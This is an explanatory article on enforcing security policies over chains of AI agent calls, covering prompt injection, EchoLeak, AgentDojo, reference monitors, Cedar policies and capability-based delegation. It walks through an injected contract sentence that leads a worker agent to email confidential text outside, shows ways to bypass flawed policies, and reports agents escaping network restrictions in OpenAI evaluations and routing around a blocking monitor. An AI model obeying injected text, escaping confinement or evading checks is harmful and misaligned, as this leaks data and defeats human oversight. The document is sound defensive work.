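# Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Chains of AI Agent Calls

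## Chains of agent calls and the need for an outside check

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop. Most of these actions are calls to tools, which are software functions such as searching a mailbox, writing a file or paying a bill. Agents also call other agents, so one person's request can pass through several models before it has any effect. Those models read emails, web pages and documents, and a stranger may have written some of that text to change what the agent does. Runtime enforcement means checking each action while the system runs, using conventional software outside the models that applies a fixed rule. The idea comes from computer security, where operating systems have long confined untrusted programs.

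### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces output; other software has to turn that output into an action. A developer sends the model a list of tools along with the user's request. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. A tool call is structured output that names one of these tools and supplies its arguments. The application reads the call, runs the matching function and returns the result to the model as text. The model then either makes another call, which repeats the cycle, or gives a final answer. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps.

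A check can run after a tool call is proposed and before it is executed. Usually the developer's own code runs the tool, so it can inspect the tool's name and arguments first and refuse the call. But Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The developer's application normally sees those calls only after they have finished, which is too late for a check inside the application to stop them.

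The schema is a weak check by itself. OpenAI offers a strict mode that guarantees arguments have the right form, but an attacker's email address has the same form as a colleague's. OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model supply values that the application already knows. A refund tool, for example, can take the order number from the application's code. OpenAI recommends this for reliability, but it also improves security, because nothing the model reads can then change the order number.

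### Handing work to other agents

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents, called sub-agents or workers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans research and gives each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its job. To the orchestrator, delegation is a tool call whose argument is a written prompt and whose result is the sub-agent's final message. The call chain is the whole sequence of delegations and calls that leads from the user's request to an action.

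Agents pass instructions down the chain as text, while authority passes separately through tools and the credentials those tools use, such as an access token that the application holds for the user. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a sub-agent inherits every tool available to its parent unless the developer lists a smaller set. Anthropic does this for a built-in sub-agent that searches code, limiting it to read-only tools, but a developer in a hurry may leave the default in place.

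The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives applications a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and agent-to-agent protocols, such as Google's A2A, let agents on different systems find one another and coordinate work. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that neither yet settles what authority a delegate should have. Each hop either reuses the original token, which grants more than the subtask needs, or carries no token, which leaves no record of who authorised what. The essay's author is developing a protocol to fill this gap and so has a stake in this argument, though the default inheritance in Anthropic's kit also supports it.

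### The contract example

Suppose that a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator reads the file and hands the formatting to a worker. The other party to the contract has slipped in a sentence that tells any AI system reading the document to send its full text to an outside address. A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of a system, and a bad run could leave this one:

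1. The user asks for a summary of the contract.
2. The orchestrator calls the file tool and reads the contract.
3. The orchestrator hands the text to the worker for formatting, and the worker inherits all the orchestrator's tools.
4. The user cancels the task.
5. The worker calls the email tool and sends the contract to the outside address.

Three things have gone wrong by the end. Confidential data has left the company. A delegate has gained the authority to send email, which it did not need to format a page. The delegate has also acted after the user cancelled the task.

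These failures can occur separately, so a measure that stops one may not stop the others. If the orchestrator sends the email before the user cancels, the contract leaks even though no delegate has gained extra authority. If the worker inherits the email tool but never uses it, nothing leaks, but the worker holds a power that nobody decided to give it. If the worker has only a file tool and saves the formatted summary after the cancellation, its authority is narrow enough and no data leaks, but the task that justified saving the file is already over.

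The O'Reilly essay describes cases similar to the first two. In its example of "scope drift", an agent with access to quarterly revenue figures passes them to a charting agent, which passes them to an outside rendering service. In its example of "ghost permissions", a summarising agent works on customer records that no policy authorised it to use. Both examples are illustrations, not reports of incidents. The evidence on cancelled tasks is more indirect. In Anthropic's research system, as its engineers first described it, the lead agent could not steer sub-agents while they ran. Anthropic's guide to sub-agents adds that their transcripts persist independently of the main conversation, by default for 30 days, and that a developer can resume a finished sub-agent with its full history. Neither document describes a worker that continues after a cancellation, but they show that a worker's state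 can outlast the conversation that created it, so ending the conversation does not prove that the worker's authority has ended.

Checking each agent separately would not catch the leak, because the orchestrator is allowed to read contracts, the worker is allowed to format text, and many agents are allowed to send email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls such security non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. Many of the threats the paper lists are anticipated and not yet widely observed, but the contract leak requires only ordinary agent actions.

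### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

The sentence in the contract is a prompt injection, which is text placed in data an agent reads that the model then treats as an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker adds instructions to the user's own input, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants them in outside material that the agent later retrieves. The contract is an indirect injection. Its author needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it, not an account on the system or knowledge of the model's internals.

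EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. An outsider could send an employee a single email, and when Copilot later used that email to answer a question, internal data would go to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, reports in *EchoLeak* that anything in the model's context was at risk, including the chat history and files that Copilot had fetched. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

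Researchers demonstrated this theft, but there is no evidence that anyone carried it out against a real victim. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft said that it had affected no customers. The attack got past Microsoft's existing defences, which included filters on Copilot's output and a classifier trained to spot injected instructions. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, blamed the design of agents in general, which handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). A year later, The Next Web reported another chain of flaws in Copilot, SearchLeak, that could have exposed emails and files after one click.

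### Why the decision belongs outside the model

An instruction in the orchestrator's prompt never to send contracts outside the company may not protect the contract. The model processes the developer's instruction and the sentence in the contract as text in a single stream, and nothing guarantees that the instruction prevails. Developers can put markers around untrusted text or train models to give it less weight, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly evaded such separation. The paper conjectures that they always will. The conjecture is unproven, but a security design that depends on its being false carries a considerable risk.

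A missing permission blocks an action regardless of how the model interprets the contract. If the worker has no email tool, or if the code behind the tool refuses outside addresses, the model can still output the call, but the application will not run it. The position paper compares this to how an operating system checks what a process requests without assuming that the program will behave well.

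The check needs a policy, a rule that specifies which actions or runs are permitted. "The worker may not send email" is a policy about actions, and software can apply it to each call in isolation. "Once any agent in the task has read the contract, no agent may email an outside address" is a policy about runs. Under this second rule, the same email is permitted in a trace without event 2 and forbidden in a trace that contains it, so the check has to keep track of earlier events. In the position paper's scheme, an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets the policy, and outside content can never widen what it permits. The check refuses a forbidden call whether it resulted from an injected instruction, an ordinary mistake or a misaligned goal in the model.

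The position paper accepts that model-level protection already stops many attacks, and that outside controls take engineering work and sometimes obstruct legitimate tasks. It argues, however, that model-level protection still leaves authorisation to a component whose behaviour varies between runs and shifts under hostile input. Adding a second model as a judge does not solve this problem, since an attacker can craft text for the judge as well.

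A more troubling objection is that capable agents may break out of their confinement, and the paper discusses a case in which they did. During internal OpenAI evaluations with some model-level safeguards switched off, agents used a shared service for software packages to get around network restrictions. They then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper attributes the escape partly to a lack of complete mediation. Complete mediation means that no protected action can take effect without passing the check, but the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. On this account the principle still holds, but the protection depends on the designers knowing every route to the outside, and large shared services offer many.

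Even a careful design cannot withhold a permission that the task requires. If the user wants the orchestrator to email the summary to a colleague, the orchestrator needs the email tool, and the policy must then distinguish between addresses or between contents.

### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Researchers often measure defences against prompt injection with the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has tools that read and change its state, user tasks such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark places the attacker's text where untrusted content would naturally appear, for instance in the body of an email.

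The first version of the benchmark had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 40 × 6 cases for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking, a total of 629 security cases. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations.

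Ordinary code does the scoring. For each user task, a function inspects the agent's answer and the state of the simulated setting before and after the run, and returns whether the agent solved the task. Another function tests whether the attacker's goal came about, for example whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. They report three figures:

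- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's intended action.

The attack success rate means little without the utility figures. Software that refused every tool call would reduce the rate to zero but make the agent useless. A false block, the denial of an action that the intended policy permits, appears only as lost utility and is hard to distinguish from the model's own failure to do the task. Weak models can also look safe. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. The rate also ignores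 partial success. One travel task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. It scored 0% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the agent often did one of the two.

One defence in the original paper is a simple test of the missing-permission argument. Before reading any untrusted data, the model selects the tools that the task needs, and the agent cannot use any others during that run. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of cases, the tools required for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, so removing the others could not help. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that even stricter isolation would leave another gap. Text in a hotel listing could make the agent recommend that hotel, and a check on tool calls would not prevent this because there would be no call to deny.

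AgentDojo's cases test a single agent with a set of tools. They can show data leaks, but they include no worker agent whose authority might grow and no task that a user cancels halfway. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark called AgentDyn adds longer workflows, plans that change along the way and helpful instructions from outside sources. The helpful instructions make the test harder for defences, because a defence that discards every instruction found in outside data will also fail some of the user's legitimate tasks. *StepGuard* uses both benchmarks to test a guard model placed before tool execution.

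## The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that checks every protected action against a policy and allows or denies it. The idea comes from a 1972 report on computer security that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism: it must run on every access, it must resist tampering, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. An agent system can meet any two of these requirements and still fail the third.

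### Anderson's requirements in an agent system

Anderson's first requirement is complete mediation, which fails if an agent can get around the check. Suppose the company in the contract example puts a check in front of its email tool. If the worker can also run code, it can connect directly to the attacker's server without calling the email tool. Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, that even perfect control over tool calls is useless if the agent can bypass those calls.

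A plugin can open a similar gap. If a formatting plugin holds its own login for a document-sharing service, the monitor can check the agent's call to the plugin, but the plugin's upload happens outside the monitor, under credentials the monitor does not control. For this reason, Silverlock treats a remote tool server as a separate boundary with its own access to other systems and its own outgoing traffic.

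Messages and memory are easier to overlook because writing text looks harmless. When the orchestrator hands the contract to the worker inside one program, the injected sentence travels with it, and a check in front of the tools receives no request. If the worker then saves the sentence to long-term memory, a later task may read it back as the agent's own note. In Silverlock's design, a policy examines restored memory and transferred inputs before the agent gets any tools. A task with unclassified inputs either starts with reduced permissions or does not start.

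Callers can also bypass the monitor by calling an agent directly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts agents and provides a gateway that checks requests to them. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, developers have been able since June 2026 to make a hosted agent accept calls only from their gateway. If a developer leaves this setting off, people may be able to reach the agent without going through the gateway, even if the gateway's policy is sound.

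Tamper resistance is hard to achieve when the agent can edit files, because its own permissions may be stored in one of them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues analyse 11 attacks on real agent products in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), by the security principle each one broke. They class an attack on the coding agent Amp, which let the attacker run arbitrary commands, as a failure of tamper resistance. Running the monitor as a separate service, under an account the agent cannot use, removes the most direct way to tamper with it. The request also needs protection, because the check is useless if the recipient changes before execution. Silverlock's design freezes the complete request, including the recipient, and executes exactly the version the monitor approved.

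The size requirement applies to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. If a language model decides which calls to allow, the model belongs to this set. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base. A model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests allows the other 1%, which an attacker can search for, and nobody can prove that the model will always apply the policy.

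A conventional policy engine takes the model out of this decision, but the trusted computing base also includes the service that issues identity tokens, the software that carries requests to the engine, the policy itself and the tools. A search tool that forwards its queries to an outside server can leak data even if the engine works perfectly. Modern policy engines can come close to meeting Anderson's third requirement, but the systems around them are usually far too large to test completely.

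### Where to put the check

Developers can place a check inside the agent framework, at a gateway in front of the tools, in the operating system or in the network. Each position gives the check different information and adds different components to the trusted computing base.

| Position | Information available | What the check misses | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Tool names, arguments, messages between agents | What a program does once it is running | The framework and the plugins inside it |
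| Gateway | Tool names, arguments, the caller's verified identity | Hand-offs inside the agent program, and any traffic that takes another route | The gateway, the token issuer and the rules that force traffic through the gateway |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The user's task and the reason for an action | The system kernel and its configuration |
| Network | Destinations, and contents where the check can decrypt them | Changes to local files, and the contents of encrypted traffic | The network controls and the absence of another route |

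*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a runtime that developers embed in their own applications, is an example of the framework position. The model proposes actions and the host application authorises them. The framework has detailed information, including the agent's memory and its sub-agents. But the paper also lists plugins, tool servers and sub-agents as threats, since each can give the agent powers that the user did not expect. The paper offers no formal guarantee of safety.

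Checks on tool calls also miss what agent-written code does when it runs. Prempti, a policy layer for AI coding agents, uses the security monitor Falco. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, describes an agent that writes, compiles and runs a malicious program. Prempti receives the compile and run commands that the agent declares, but no information about what the program then does to the machine. CNCF recommends monitoring inside the Linux kernel to observe the program's behavior and describes Prempti as a complement to a sandbox.

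Another remedy is to give the agent a language in which it cannot bypass the check. *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, an open-source system from AWS for running scripts in such a language. The language has no built-in access to the computer. A script can only use operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each one against a policy when the script invokes it. The agent can therefore write new code without gaining any new way to reach the computer, but it must do its work with those operations.

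A check can also have complete information in a form that is useless for writing rules. Browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule based on the position of a click can hardly distinguish publishing a comment from deleting an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce. Those requests indicate the action more clearly, whichever button the agent pressed.

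These positions work best together. A network rule can stop a connection that exploits a bug in the framework, while the framework can distinguish reading a record from changing it, which the network often cannot. Silverlock recommends that the two fail independently where possible. They still share the policy and the record of what the task has done, so an error in the policy or that record affects both positions.

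### One request under Cedar

AgentCore Policy, which AWS made generally available on 3 March 2026, puts the check at a gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) says it lets security teams set rules without modifying the agent's code. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so every evaluation ends.

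AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how the system handles one call:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call along with a signed token. The token contains claims about the caller, such as a user name or a role.
2. The gateway turns these into a Cedar request with four parts. The principal is the caller named in the token, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds the tool's arguments. The token's claims become tags on the principal.
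3. Cedar evaluates the policies against the request. Each policy either permits or forbids, and applies only if its conditions hold.
4. If any forbid policy matches, the answer is deny. If none does and at least one permit policy matches, the answer is allow. If nothing matches, the answer is deny.

An engine with no policies therefore denies everything. For the contract example, the company might write one policy that permits email to its own addresses and another that forbids workers from sending any email.

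```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTool__send_email",
  resource
)
when { context.input.recipient like "*@example.com" };

forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTool__send_email",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("agent_role") &&
  principal.getTag("agent_role") == "worker"
};
```

The asterisk stands for any run of characters. The two policies give these decisions:

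| Caller | Recipient | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Colleague | Yes | No | Allow |
| Orchestrator | Outside address | No | No | Deny |
| Worker | Colleague | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Worker | Outside address | No | Yes | Deny |

The last row is the leak from the contract example, and either policy would stop it. The result in the third row depends on the rule that forbid overrides permit. The order of the policies doesn't matter, so an administrator can add a prohibition without deciding where it goes in a list.

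The gateway also uses Cedar before the agent makes any call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that when an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves off any that the policies would always deny. The model then does not learn from the list that those tools exist, which limits what an injected instruction can exploit. Administrators can also run the engine in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. This helps them find false blocks before a policy goes live, but the policy does not block any calls during that time.

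### Deterministic rules can still be wrong

A deterministic check always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. Cedar's checks are deterministic, so its decisions are easy to reproduce in an audit. Determinism does not guarantee that a check is correct, meaning that it gives the verdict the policy's author intended. The two policies above are deterministic, yet they contain at least two mistakes.

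The permit policy checks only the end of the recipient field. If the email tool accepts several addresses separated by commas, an agent can put the attacker's address first and a colleague's second. The string then ends in the company's domain, so Cedar allows the call. Requiring the field to exactly match an address on an approved list would close this gap.

The forbid policy has a different flaw, as it applies only when the token contains a claim that marks the caller as a worker. If the token service omits that claim, or if the worker reuses the orchestrator's token, the forbid policy doesn't match and the permit policy alone decides. Requiring the orchestrator's role in the permit policy would be safer, because a token without a role would then match no policy and Cedar would deny the call. Reusing the orchestrator's token would still defeat the rule, because Cedar can distinguish two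 agents only if something outside it has given them different identities.

Even a correctly written rule depends on the facts it receives. AWS distinguishes claims in the token, which the model cannot alter, from arguments that the model supplies. Checking an argument is safe when the argument determines the effect. If a policy limits refunds to $500 and the tool pays the amount in the call, the model cannot get around the limit by stating a false amount.

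A policy check is less reliable when it depends on an argument that only describes a fact about the world. One of AWS's own examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and the policy takes that date from the tool call's input. If an injected instruction leads the model to supply a recent date for an old order, Cedar will compare the false date with today's, and the rule will not block the refund. The rule works only if the refund tool looks up the real date or trusted code fills in the field.

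Since June 2026, AgentCore policies have also been able to use scores from Amazon's content filters. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a policy can refuse a call when a "prompt-attack score" is too high. The policy compares the score with a threshold deterministically, but the score itself is an estimate, and an attacker who can write text that scores low will get past the check. Such a rule can add protection, but it gives less assurance than a rule about a recipient's address.

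Policy enforcement can be deterministic and correct without providing complete mediation. Even if the email policies were corrected, they would have no effect on a worker that opens its own network connection. AWS accordingly claims enforcement only for tool traffic that goes through the gateway.

### AgentSpec and Progent

Two research systems from 2025 sit closer to the agent and apply rules to its individual actions. A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent attempts a payment (the trigger) above a set amount (the condition), the rule might require the user to confirm it before it goes ahead (the response). In Progent, developers write rules for which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and specify what happens instead when a rule blocks a call.

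These responses are more flexible than Cedar's allow or deny, and an agent that receives an explanation or a request for confirmation may still finish its task. But some of them weaken the guarantee. *AgentSpec* also lets a rule have a language model reflect on the risky action before the agent proceeds. The rule's trigger and condition remain deterministic, but the final decision is made by a language model, the kind of component the monitor was supposed to replace. User confirmation weakens the guarantee less, though people who see many requests tend to approve them by reflex.

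There is little independent evidence on these systems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies after a search of six databases in May 2026. It places *AgentSpec* in a group of peer-reviewed system papers with clear methods but curated benchmarks, a limited range of settings and no independent replication. Results from such a paper show that the rules can work on the cases its authors chose, but not how often the rules would fail or obstruct legitimate work in an ordinary company.

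The review's evidence on per-action checks in general is mixed. Runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents. In a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but when it blocked one unsafe route, the agents found others. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and note that the evidence for it comes from a single study. If the finding holds elsewhere, the share of unsafe actions blocked is a poor measure of success, because one remaining unsafe route may be enough to spoil the task.

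### Permitted reading, then permitted sending

Suppose the orchestrator must also email outside suppliers, and the company adds a policy that permits this. The orchestrator can then read the confidential contract and email it to a supplier without exceeding its permissions at either step.

Better rules of the same kind cannot solve this. Cedar evaluates the email using only the principal, action, resource and context of that one request. Those four parts can be the same whether or not the model has read the contract, for instance if the email contains only a link to a shared document. Cedar's determinism makes it trustworthy, but it also means that identical requests get the same answer, so Cedar must allow both emails or deny both. A policy that searches the email body for phrases from the contract can miss leaks, because the model can summarise, translate or encode the text.

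AWS acknowledged this limit in August 2026, when it introduced controls that keep state. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives two examples in which every call passes when the gateway judges it alone. In one, an agent looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different account number. In the other, an agent places a series of orders that are each below the approval threshold but together exceed the budget.

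The new policies can refer to earlier events in the same session. For each session, the engine stores the actions, who requested them, their input and output fields, and whether they completed or were denied. A condition can look back at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, and a session expires after 24 hours without activity. AWS introduced rate limits at the same time, which keep separate counts of requests, model tokens and new connections per second or per minute. If the rate limiter has a temporary error, it lets the affected request through, so it is better suited to controlling costs than to protecting the contract.

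The stored history lets a policy block the supplier email once the orchestrator has read the contract, but only within the same session. The calling application supplies the session identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. If the application reads the contract in one session and sends the email in another, the engine finds no record of the reading and allows the email.

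## Capabilities and narrowing delegation

Cedar's policies give rights to callers. If the orchestrator may email suppliers, it may do so in every task and for any reason, including a reason it found in a contract. Capabilities tie rights more closely to the work. A capability is an unforgeable reference or token that names a resource and grants specific rights to it. An orchestrator can receive capabilities for one task and hand some of them to a worker. Attenuation means passing on a capability with the same rights or fewer.

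### The confused deputy

The classic argument for capabilities comes from an incident that the software architect Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX so that it could record statistics about its own use there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

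A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. In this case the user supplied the name of the billing file, and the compiler opened it with its own permission. The user could not have written to the file directly, and the compiler would not have chosen it unprompted. Hardy traces the problem to "authority stemming from two sources", which the compiler could not keep separate.

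Simpler repairs did not work. The compiler could not refuse to write output to other directories, because users had good reasons to send it there. Checking for the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

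In a capability system, the staff would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file alone, and the user would supply a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. The user has no capability for the billing file, so the user cannot pass one to the compiler.

The contract leak has the same structure. The contract's author supplies an outside address, and the worker can send to it because it inherited the email tool. In other cases, the user lacks authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. Having the agent act with the employee's permissions fixes this. It would not protect the contract, because the user is allowed both to read the contract and to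 send email.

### Access lists, roles and capabilities

An access list belongs to a resource and names everyone who may use it. If the worker is on the access list for the company's email service, the service will send the contract to the outside address when the worker asks, regardless of where the address came from. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this kind of right "ambient authority" because a program uses it without having to select it.

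A role groups rights by type of job. The company could stop the leak by defining a formatter role that cannot send email. But the role applies to every agent that has it, in every task. If one formatting job has to end with an email, administrators must either let all formatters send email or create another role for that job. Suresh and Gao (2026) add in *AGENTCAP* that policies based on identities and roles commonly grant authority for a whole session rather than for a particular task or call.

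With capabilities, the worker starts with no rights. The orchestrator gives it one capability, which returns text to the user who made the request. The address in the contract is only text to the worker, because reading an address does not create a capability to reach it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority", meaning that a program cannot refer to a resource without also having the right to use it.

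This protection is lost if the capability doesn't specify which resource it covers. If an email tool accepts any address, text the agent reads can still determine where the agent uses its authority to send email. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found this gap in the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A separate check against a fixed list of verified accounts refused the same call.

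### Misuse of a right the agent needs

Capabilities do not prevent every unintended use of authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the typical case for agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), work out which attacks capabilities stop. By their definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every resource an attacker wants to change, either the attacker's behaviour doesn't affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same thing there directly. Capabilities guarantee this when the attacker has to supply the resource, as in the compiler example, but not when the deputy already holds the right and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. For example, a program that copies a stranger's text into a protected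 database is still a confused deputy, even if it holds a proper capability for the database.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities are sufficient if the deputy starts with no rights to protected resources beyond those the attacker has. They call this condition extremely strong, and a useful agent will almost always violate it. The orchestrator must be able to write to the user, so the injected sentence can still affect the summary, for example by causing the model to leave out a penalty clause.

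An orchestrator that holds several capabilities, such as one for the contract and another for emailing a supplier, creates another risk. If the agent framework automatically uses whichever capability makes a call succeed, the agent is back to ambient authority. Miller and colleagues compare this to trying every key on a ring until one opens the door. Each request therefore has to specify which capability it relies on.

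Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, tries to narrow the remaining gap by checking where sensitive arguments came from. For example, it accepts a payment recipient that appears in the user's request but rejects one that appears only in a document the agent read. On AgentDojo's 949 attacks, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o, and from 33.23% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o tried to produce a misleading answer, which needed no tool call. The others used arguments or data fields that the policy did not cover. Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, so the zero success rate applies only to known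 tasks and fixed attacks.

### Grants in DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply capabilities to delegation between agents, and their main example is also a confidential contract. DelegateGuard is a reference monitor that keeps a table of capabilities outside the models. Each capability refers to a grant with seven parts:

```
G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩
```

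- h is the holder, the agent that may use the grant.
- p is the purpose, written as a path such as `contract.summarize/format`.
- L is the set of labels, which mark the kinds of data the holder may move.
- O is the set of permitted operations.
- S is the set of permitted sinks, the places to which data can go.
- d is the remaining depth, the number of further hand-offs the grant allows.
- r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

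An action *a* states who is acting (h_a), for what purpose (p_a), with which operation (o_a), on data with which labels (L_a), and to which sink (s_a). The monitor allows it under a capability *c* only if every part of this test holds:

```
allow(a, c)  ⇔   h_a = h
             and  p_a ⪯ p
             and  o_a ∈ O
             and  L_a ⊆ L
             and  s_a ∈ S
             and  c and all its ancestors are active
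```

The symbol ⪯ means that one purpose equals another or lies below it in the path. Formatting a summary lies below summarising, for instance.

An agent that delegates asks the monitor to create a child grant G′ from its own grant G. The attenuation rule is:

```
G′ ⊑ G  ⇔   p′ ⪯ p  and  L′ ⊆ L  and  O′ ⊆ O
        and  S′ ⊆ S  and  d′ < d
```

The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. The rule does not restrict the holder, since delegation exists to give authority to a different agent.

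In the contract example, the orchestrator and the formatter could hold these grants. The paper gives no depths for them, but 1 and 0 suit a task with a single hand-off.

| Part | Orchestrator | Formatter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` |
| Labels | `contract.confidential` | `contract.confidential` |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
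| Sinks | `user.response`, `internal` | `user.response` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 |
| Revoked | No | No |

The formatter's grant satisfies the attenuation rule because its purpose lies below the orchestrator's, its labels are the same, its operations and sinks are subsets of the orchestrator's, and 0 is less than 1.

Suppose the formatter now transmits the finished summary to `user.response`. The monitor allows the call because the formatter holds the grant, the purpose matches, transmitting is a permitted operation, the label and sink are in their respective sets, and both grants are active.

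If the injected sentence causes the formatter to try to send the same text to `external.webhook`, a web address outside the company, the monitor denies the call because that address is not among the formatter's sinks. The call still meets the other five conditions.

The sentence might instead mislead the orchestrator into requesting a formatter with the sinks `user.response` and `external.webhook`. The orchestrator's own sinks are only `user.response` and `internal`, so the monitor refuses to create the grant. The formatter could not create a helper either, because its depth is zero.

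The test checks labels and sinks separately, so a grant with two labels and two sinks permits all four combinations. Suppose a task must send contract data to the user and product information to a supplier. A single grant covering both would also let contract data go to the supplier. Two separate grants prevent this. They also distinguish the two supplier emails that Cedar had to treat alike, because the supplier grant does not include the contract's label. This works only if the label stays on the text after the model summarises it.

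### Why no descendant exceeds the root grant

Tran-Truong and colleagues sketch a proof by induction that delegation never adds authority. Let G₀ be the root grant that the system creates from the user's request, and let G₁, G₂ and so on be the grants further down one chain. The claim is that every grant Gₖ in the chain satisfies:

```
pₖ ⪯ p₀,   Lₖ ⊆ L₀,   Oₖ ⊆ O₀,   Sₖ ⊆ S₀,   dₖ ≤ d₀ − k
```

For k = 0 the claim compares the root grant with itself, so it holds.

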